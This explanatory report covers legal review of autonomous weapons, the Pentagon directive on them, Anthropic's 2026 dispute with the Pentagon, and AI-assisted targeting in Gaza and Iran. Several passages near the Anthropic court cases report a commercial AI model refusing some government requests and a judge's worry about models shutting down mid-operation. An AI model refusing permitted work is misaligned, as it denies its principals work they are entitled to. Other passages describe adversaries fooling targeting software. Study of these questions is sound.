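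No treaty sets a maximum error rate. Using the munition on the country road would almost certainly be unlawful, since the army could hardly claim to be directing it at military targets. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about using it near the front. Some would compare the munition with a pilot, who also makes mistakes. Others would ask why 500 civilian vehicles are there and whether the army could attack somewhere with fewer civilians.

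A time limit reduces the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles an hour use a road and no military vehicle appears. In ten minutes the munition would scan about 17 of them and have a 29 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Over two hours it would scan 200, and the chance would be about 98 per cent. Even ten minutes is too long over this road, so a time limit is useful only together with a limit on place. A short flight also gives the commander's information about who is in the area less time to go out of date.

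Limiting the software to tanks helps because tanks look less like civilian vehicles than army lorries do. Suppose ten of the 20 military vehicles on the country road are tanks, and the software finds nine of them and mistakes only one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. It would then flag nine tanks and about one civilian vehicle. The army would give up its chance to hit the lorries. About one target in ten would still be wrong, which is a lot, but far better than one in two.

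The other benefit doesn't depend on the software's accuracy. A program could recognise every army lorry and still hit one carrying refugees, because a lorry's shape doesn't show who is inside. That mistake is much less likely with a tank.

These sums are also accurate only if the errors are spread evenly, which they may not be. If one in fifty of the civilian vehicles tested was a combine harvester, and the software wrongly flagged every harvester but no other civilian vehicle, the error rate would still be 2 per cent. The munition would then pose little risk to civilian vehicles in winter but a serious risk during the August harvest. As well as the error rate, the lawyer needs a list of which vehicles the software got wrong and in what conditions.

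### Conditions of approval

On this evidence the lawyer could reasonably approve the munition for limited use.

| What the tests found | Condition |
|---|---|
| The software confuses lorries and harvesters | Tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles only |
| Nobody tested it in towns | Open country only, after reconnaissance has found no civilian traffic |
| Reconnaissance goes out of date quickly | No more than 15 minutes over the target area |
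| Errors rise in snow and dust | No use in either until further tests |
| The radio link sometimes fails | The munition must disarm itself if it loses contact |

Australia's official 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, calls such terms "employment considerations". The ICRC advises writing them into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. It would be safer to build some of them into the machine. A timer, for example, would still apply if a tired crew overlooked a page in the manual, and it would be hard to get round. Sweden's review body can ask for such design changes.

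Buchan gives a similar example of a driverless vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer would send commanders a checklist of these conditions. If the technical experts cannot show that a system is predictable, explainable and secure, Buchan would expect stricter terms, such as defensive use only or direct human control throughout. If those terms did not work, the army could not use the system.

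A sound technical explanation of the test results matters because the software may have passed by relying on the wrong clue. It might have learned to recognise tanks partly from the muddy tracks behind them, and the tests would not reveal this if every tank in them had left tracks. Buchan warns that a system that passes without such an explanation may have done so more by luck than by judgement.

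The review can show the commander how far the fragments travel, but it cannot settle whether a particular strike would be proportionate, because the lawyer doesn't know who will be standing near the tank. The commander must still decide whether every strike the munition might make during those 15 minutes would be lawful, and needs the error figures to do so. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting, where participants stressed that users and their legal advisers must understand the conditions for which a weapon passed its review.

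### When the software changes

Six months later the manufacturer sends an update, which it describes as an improvement because the software now recognises 97 per cent of military vehicles. However, the share of civilian vehicles the software wrongly flags has risen from 2 to 4 per cent. On the country road it would still flag about 19 military vehicles, along with about 39 civilian ones instead of 20. A reviewer should care much more about the civilian figure, because missing a tank is a military problem but seldom a legal one.

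States and scholars disagree about when a change to a weapon requires a new review. Buchan would require one if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but changing defensive cyber software so that it attacks enemy networks would. He rejects the view that armies must review AI weapons continuously. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including in service. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability.

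Buchan's test works well for a change such as a lighter airframe, because an engineer can predict its effects. The test is harder to apply to learned software, because retraining can improve the recognition of tanks while making the recognition of tractors worse, and nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing it. An army could run the same tests after every update and call the lawyers back if the error rate for any type of civilian vehicle has risen. This would be quicker than a full review each time, which matters in a war where the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks and outdated software makes more mistakes.

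The munition can also become less reliable without any change to its software. If the manufacturer trained and tested it in a dry country in summer and the army uses it in a wet one in autumn, the 2 per cent figure may no longer hold. Enemies can also cause errors on purpose. Buchan mentions people altering a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport vehicle. The text that UN experts discussed in August 2026 therefore called for testing in realistic and variable environments.

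The ICRC's guide advises reviewing a weapon again whenever new evidence emerges about its performance or effects, even after the army has bought it. If three of the first 40 munitions hit tractors, the army should stop using them and repeat the review. It will learn about those strikes only if crews save the video and someone examines where each munition struck.

If a weapon keeps learning during its flight, the version that attacks is not the one that passed the tests. The ICRC's position paper treats weapons whose functioning changes in this way after activation as potentially indiscriminate by nature, because the user cannot understand or predict what they will do. The lawyer can avoid this problem by approving one numbered version of the software on the condition that it does not learn in the field. The army would lose some ability to adapt, but could still collect the video and retrain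 the software at home.

All of this requires the manufacturer's cooperation. Sari and Evans, in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that industry now drives much of the development of military AI but has no duty to make its products comply with the law of armed conflict. They also criticise the British defence ministry for publishing detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but very little on the law. A buyer can partly make up for industry's lack of a duty by writing a contract that requires notice of every update and a description of the training data.

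### Sensors and software in a network

So far in this example, the munition has found its targets with its own camera. But armies increasingly connect their equipment, so a radar, another drone and an analysis program might each help choose the target. This makes it harder to say exactly what the lawyers should review.

Aurel Sari raised this problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 13 October 2026). The UN text of September 2026 treats weapons and other technology "operating together" as one autonomous weapon if the combination can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. Sari's example is a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, although the battery can fire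 without them.

Sari argues that under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed information to one, and Article 36 might then require a review of the sensor. He doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw, but says it is unclear whether the states intended it. The chair of the talks said the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

The effect would probably be smaller in Britain, which already reviews data links and targeting software, than in a country that reviews only explosive weapons. In either country, the lawyer still could not test every combination of radar, drone and program that might guide the munition, because the parts of a network can change from one attack to the next. A workable condition would be to let the munition accept targets only from sources that the army has tested with it. The commander could not use any other source until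 someone had tested it.

The review would need to cover the parts working together as well as separately. A radar that reports "vehicle, tracked" and a program that classifies every tracked vehicle as a tank might each pass their own tests, but together they would direct the munition at a bulldozer.

### Secrecy, self-judgement and foresight

Critics of Article 36 usually object that states review their own weapons in secret and cannot predict how soldiers will use them. The Protocol provides no inspector to check the reviews. Parties must tell one another about their review procedures if asked, but don't have to share their findings, so other governments may never learn that a state skipped a review or did it badly.

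Secrecy can hide the fact that a weapon was never reviewed. According to the campaign group Article 36, which is named after the provision, the British armed forces minister Nick Harvey told members of parliament that a review had found certain weapons acceptable under the Geneva Conventions, when no review had taken place. Harvey apologised, said he had made the error in good faith, and ordered officials to carry out a review.

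Governments answer that a review contains classified details of how a weapon performs. Some of these should stay secret, since an enemy could exploit knowing, for example, that the munition failed in snow. But that doesn't justify hiding whether a review took place, when it took place, which version of the software it covered and who signed it. If Britain had published those facts, anyone could have caught Harvey's mistake. Some states have been more open. The ICRC's guide cites a US Army lawyer who reported in 2001 that most American review reports were unclassified and available to the public on request.

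States have recently become more willing to describe their review methods to one another. Australia convened expert meetings on the review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on the third meeting, held in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025, where officials presented their national practice. Such meetings can help a state without a review procedure set one up, but they don't let anyone check another state's conclusions about a particular weapon.

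Part of the worry about states judging their own weapons is that reviewers may feel pressure to approve them. A lawyer who objects after ten years of development may be blamed for wasting billions. Reviewing a weapon early, when little has been spent, reduces this pressure, as does including people from outside the defence ministry. Sweden's review body, for example, is appointed by the government and includes an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. Even if a review approves a weapon, the state remains responsible for any unlawful attack made with it.

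*Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), quotes an American government statement that it has at least two stages of legal review. Lawyers first ask whether the law of war bans the weapon altogether, and other reviews then examine each specific operation. This deals well with the problem of foresight for an ordinary missile, because the second review can consider the actual target. For the loitering munition, the second lawyer knows only the area and the time. That review can still prevent a launch over the country road, provided that the lawyer has the error figures from the first review.

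Article 36 (2016) reported that campaigners and a few states doubted whether better national reviews were the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. The example gives one reason for such doubts. After looking at the same tests, one careful state might accept a 2 per cent error rate near the front and another might refuse it, without either breaching the Protocol. A treaty limiting autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, in places without civilians, would leave much less room for that difference. Armies would still need reviews under such a treaty to find out whether the munition can distinguish a tank from a harvester.

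## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its dispute with Anthropic

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before it is fielded, unless it belongs to an exempt category. These approvals are in addition to a lawyer's. The department now calls itself the Department of War. In 2026 the directive became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon answered that existing law and policy were enough.

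### The version in force

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the 3 September deadline or since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force in December 2026.

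The order to rewrite the directive worried some members of Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if an update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS and an article in Just Security, an online law journal, called for clearer definitions. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software and sensors behind a strike as a weapon system, while the article argued for tightening the existing terms without an overhaul.

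Congress has not rewritten the directive, but its defence act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers of the directive, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A Senate committee has since proposed putting much of the directive into law in a pending defence bill for 2027.

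### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Under the directive, designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot, because an officer can also exercise judgment by deciding to switch the weapon on in a particular place, for a particular time and against a particular kind of target.

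A ship's missile-defence gun shows why the Pentagon would want a rule of this kind. An incoming missile may leave the crew only a few seconds, too little time to approve every burst. The captain exercises judgment beforehand, by deciding that an attack is likely, that no friendly aircraft are nearby and that the gun should be in automatic mode. A sailor then monitors the gun and can stop it from firing.

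The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. American diplomats have explained that it varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's phrase has lacked a clear definition. A single standard would not suit both a ship's gun and an attack drone well, but without one, it is hard to prove that an official has approved a weapon that leaves too little room for human judgment.

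The directive sets conditions that a weapon has to meet but does not ban any weapon. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, an official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

### The reviews, the exemptions and the waiver

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, and adding an override button does not take a weapon outside the definition.

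Before formal development begins, three officials review the proposal: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment and has safeguards against failure and tampering. They also require a preliminary legal review and a realistic testing plan.

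Testers must then show that the weapon works in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further instructions from the operator. The directive sets no maximum duration, area or error rate.

Operators must receive training on what the weapon can and cannot do. The weapon's screens must show them what it is doing, and operators must have clear procedures for switching it on and off.

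The second senior review comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials look at test results instead of plans. They also check the training and the final legal review. An approved weapon needs another senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment fundamentally alter its design or use. That is a higher threshold than the "material" change that Buchan would use for a legal review.

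Several kinds of weapon skip both senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some electronic jamming

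These weapons must still meet the requirements for human judgment, testing, training and legal review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews but not the legal review. A deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, also approved the 2023 directive, so the same office can issue the rules and exempt a weapon from the most demanding part of them.

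### A ship's gun and a drone swarm

Suppose the navy wants a new gun to shoot down missiles, and the army wants a swarm of 40 drones that search an area and choose which vehicles to attack. Both weapons would be autonomous under the directive.

| | Ship's gun | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviews | Exempt, if supervised and used only to defend the crewed ship against objects | Required before development and before fielding |
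| Where human judgment enters | The captain decides when to use automatic mode | The commander chooses the area, the period and the type of vehicle |
| Limits | The gun's range and the duration of the threat | A drone that cannot finish within its time or area must stop or ask |
| Testing | Fast missiles, decoys, friendly aircraft nearby | Decoys, jamming, civilian traffic |
| Training | When to leave automatic mode off, and how to stop it | What the software confuses, and how to recall the drones |
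| In an urgent case | No senior review to waive | The deputy secretary may waive both senior reviews |

Exempting the gun from senior review makes sense when it fires at missiles over open sea. But the exemption depends on the gun firing at objects, and a navy lawyer could argue that this includes attacking speedboats with people aboard, which the gun could then sink by itself. The case for skipping senior review is much weaker for boats, because a fishing boat may look like an attacker and its crew cannot turn back before the gun fires.

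The swarm is not exempt, even if an operator can recall it, because it attacks rather than defends. In the first review, officials might ask whether a commander can foresee which vehicles will enter the area during a two-hour search. They could require a shorter search or restrict the drones to tanks, much as the lawyer did with the loitering munition. But they could also approve the swarm as proposed, because the directive lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

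Developers of a drone swarm might avoid the senior reviews by changing how the operator assigns targets. If an operator marks one column of tanks on a map and the drones may attack only that column, the swarm could qualify as semi-autonomous, because a person has selected a specific group. If the operator instead marks a valley and the drones may attack any tank in it, the software is selecting the targets. The hardware may be identical in both cases, and an army that wants to save time by avoiding the reviews has a reason to describe the valley as a "target group".

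If an army skipped a required review, it would break an internal order, and the Pentagon could discipline those responsible. The breach alone would not make a resulting strike unlawful, and the directive gives victims no right to sue. Outsiders might never hear about the breach. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Under the newer reporting duties, some members of Congress should at least learn of a waiver.

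### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted in writing

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's large language model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records these facts as undisputed and gives the fullest public account of the negotiations.

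In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a wider Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

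Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better test results might therefore have removed the company's objection to autonomous weapons, but not the one to surveillance. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

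The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that the Pentagon also considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them.

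That second argument does not fit the directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's clause would have kept Claude out of the imaginary swarm. The directive would allow Claude in the swarm after two senior reviews, or without either if the deputy secretary granted a waiver. The Pentagon could fairly say that its policy regulated such weapons, but the policy did not ban the uses that Anthropic's clause did.

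The clause was also narrower than it appeared from the public argument. It concerned lethal autonomous warfare, so it did not prohibit the use of software that helps people choose targets, including the reported use of Claude in the Iran strikes. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the clause, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude or shut down a model it had delivered. It would have had to rely on the Pentagon to comply, or learn of a breach from somebody else.

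### From negotiation to blacklisting

Amodei negotiated mostly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also takes part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons. Their emails were polite, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The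 threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that the technology could not safely handle some uses. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

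The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded the company from supplying national security systems. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the court the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By then customers had begun to reconsider their contracts, and more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with questions.

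Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic two days after he signed a memorandum calling its behaviour an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
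|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Final ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October |

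Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could do neither once it had delivered a model, the government argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update instead.

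Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond before punishing it, and had misused the statute. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's restrictions.

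In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that Hegseth had acted within his authority. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

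The judges differed over how much weight to give the government's distrust of a supplier. Katsas had said at the hearing that even without a remote kill switch, the Pentagon still had an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin answered that every model of this kind is opaque, so unpredictability cannot explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

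Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. But removing two sentences from a contract would not change how Claude behaves. The Pentagon already tests each new model before using it, which is a more direct way to find out whether the model will refuse an order.

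As of November, the Washington case was still open, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The San Francisco ruling stops the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI in fully autonomous weapons.

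Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June. The Pentagon also said it would no longer rely on a single provider.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer, which cited the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

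OpenAI published an extract from its agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, but said it would not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cited the January 2023 directive by date, so a looser new version of the directive might not automatically change the contract.

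| | Anthropic's proposed terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses | All lawful purposes |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden only where law or policy requires human control |
| Who decides what is forbidden | The contract | Mostly the government |

This looks like a compromise, but its effect depends largely on what policy requires. Because the directive requires appropriate judgment and not human approval of each attack, OpenAI's clause might allow its model in a swarm that had passed the senior reviews. In a message to his staff that the press later obtained, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost, but the wording of OpenAI's clause gives his complaint some support. Some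 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

xAI's terms are less clear from public accounts. If they simply permit every lawful use, the contract adds no limit of its own, and the swarm would face only the directive and the law of war.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters cannot remove a software company's head, and if each supplier wrote its own limits, a commander using five models might have to work under five sets of rules.

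Michael also complained that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is right, he had reason to object, because troops defending a base against missiles would not have time to call a supplier.

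Dropping the exceptions or agreeing on them in advance could have met that objection. Refusing to sell a product for one use doesn't put a company in command of an army, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon replace it. The maker may also know more than the buyer about how a model fails. Sari and Evans criticised the lack of any duty on industry to make military AI comply with the law of war. If a supplier declines a use because its own tests suggest the model is not ready, it is voluntarily doing part of what such a duty might require.

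The argument for deferring to elected government is also weaker than it seems when applied to the directive, which Congress did not pass. A deputy secretary approved it, a later one can waive its senior reviews, and in June the president ordered it rewritten within three months. A supplier that agreed to "all lawful uses" because it trusted the 2023 safeguards could still be bound by that agreement if the safeguards were weakened.

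The Pentagon can reply that a waiver leaves the legal review and the law of war in place. It may also need a waiver if, for example, an enemy's new drones are killing soldiers every day, because waiting months for two committees could lead to more deaths than fielding a defence early. This is a good argument for having a waiver, but not for letting one official grant it without a time limit, a public record or a later review of the weapon.

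Anthropic's policy had much the same weakness, because the company could have waived it or dropped it under commercial pressure, and the public would have had even less say. The policy also bound only one supplier. It might have kept Claude out of an autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon could have built the same weapon with another company's model.

Hegseth's argument about democratic authority therefore supports a statute better than it supports an "any lawful use" clause. The bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June would write the directive's rule on human judgment and its review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require systems to let people supervise them and stop an attack, to have a fail-safe for manual control, and to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near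 misses, and AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Republicans on the committee accepted this text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so the text is not a campaign against autonomous weapons. Hegseth is moving in that direction anyway. He proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command this autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

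A statute would stop a deputy secretary from abolishing the reviews by signing a new directive, but it would not by itself make them rigorous. Under the bill, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If the final text keeps the current waiver, the drone swarm could still go into service without either senior review.

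## Human approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

The Pentagon's senior reviews, and the clause Anthropic wanted in its contract, concerned weapons that can attack without a person's approval. In Gaza and Iran, the software that has drawn the most attention only supports decisions, and an officer approves each target. The law therefore depends on those officers to catch the software's mistakes. Insiders in both wars have told journalists that officers had very little time to catch them.

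### What officers said about Lavender

The Israeli army has a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings as targets, and one called Lavender, which suggests people. The fullest account of Lavender is Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

By their account, Lavender learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior militants. The number marked depended on the threshold, and a senior officer said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

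About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's results without looking at the intelligence behind them. The senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man, for example by listening to his voice. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and aircraft bombed the house. Two officers said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

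Israel's army, the IDF (2024), calls reports that the systems select targets by themselves "completely false". In a description last updated in October 2026, it says Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then assesses the expected civilian harm from that individual strike and decides whether to carry it out.

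Both accounts could be partly true, because the army is describing what its procedures require and the officers were describing what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly argues that these tools could be a useful starting point if the army employed enough analysts to investigate each suggestion. But the accounts conflict directly on whether the shortcut was allowed, since the officers said the army had authorised it and the army says its rules do not permit one.

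No outsider has been able to settle this. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations, but could not document when or where the army used them. It did find data that the army had put online, apparently by mistake, including projections of civilian harm from attacks in particular areas.

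The officers' statements are also hard to reconcile on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended at about the time the army supposedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender. Another said that everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. So even if all six officers are right, their statements don't establish how many people died after a 20-second check.

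### What the figures would imply

If officers had spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people, the checking would have taken about 206 hours in total, or a little over two hours for a hundred officers working at once. The table shows how long the same hundred officers, working eight hours a day, would need for slower checks.

| Time spent on each person | Total hours | Working days for 100 officers |
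|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About a quarter of a day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 23 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 93 |

An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. If the sample held 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The error rate would also have changed whenever officers moved the threshold, and lowering it would normally have caused more mistakes.

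The staff who checked the sample reportedly asked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. The legal test for who may be attacked is narrower, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and its police officers and civil defence workers are generally civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. One source said the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers labelled as operatives. If the checkers used the same loose label, they could have counted a target as correct even though the army had no right to attack that person.

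According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a classified database showed that by May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants. That is less than a quarter of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak, so most of them had probably survived until then. The 3,700 is therefore an estimate of people mistakenly exposed to attack, not of people killed. It leaves out their families and neighbours, who would have been in the house too.

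Some of the officers defended the system. The senior one said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, because angry and exhausted people make mistakes too, and nobody has published an error rate for the officers working without Lavender. But it supports using Lavender alongside a careful check, which the army reportedly dropped.

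### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work on targets at once and planners had prepared some long before.

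On that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. According to Just Security, the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and had since been brightly painted and given playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the Pentagon's databases of possible targets, still listed the school as a military site.

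American officials have confirmed very little about the strike. According to Particle News, the head of US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets and that humans gave the approval. The military had not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the school when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) described the military's new targeting procedures in September.

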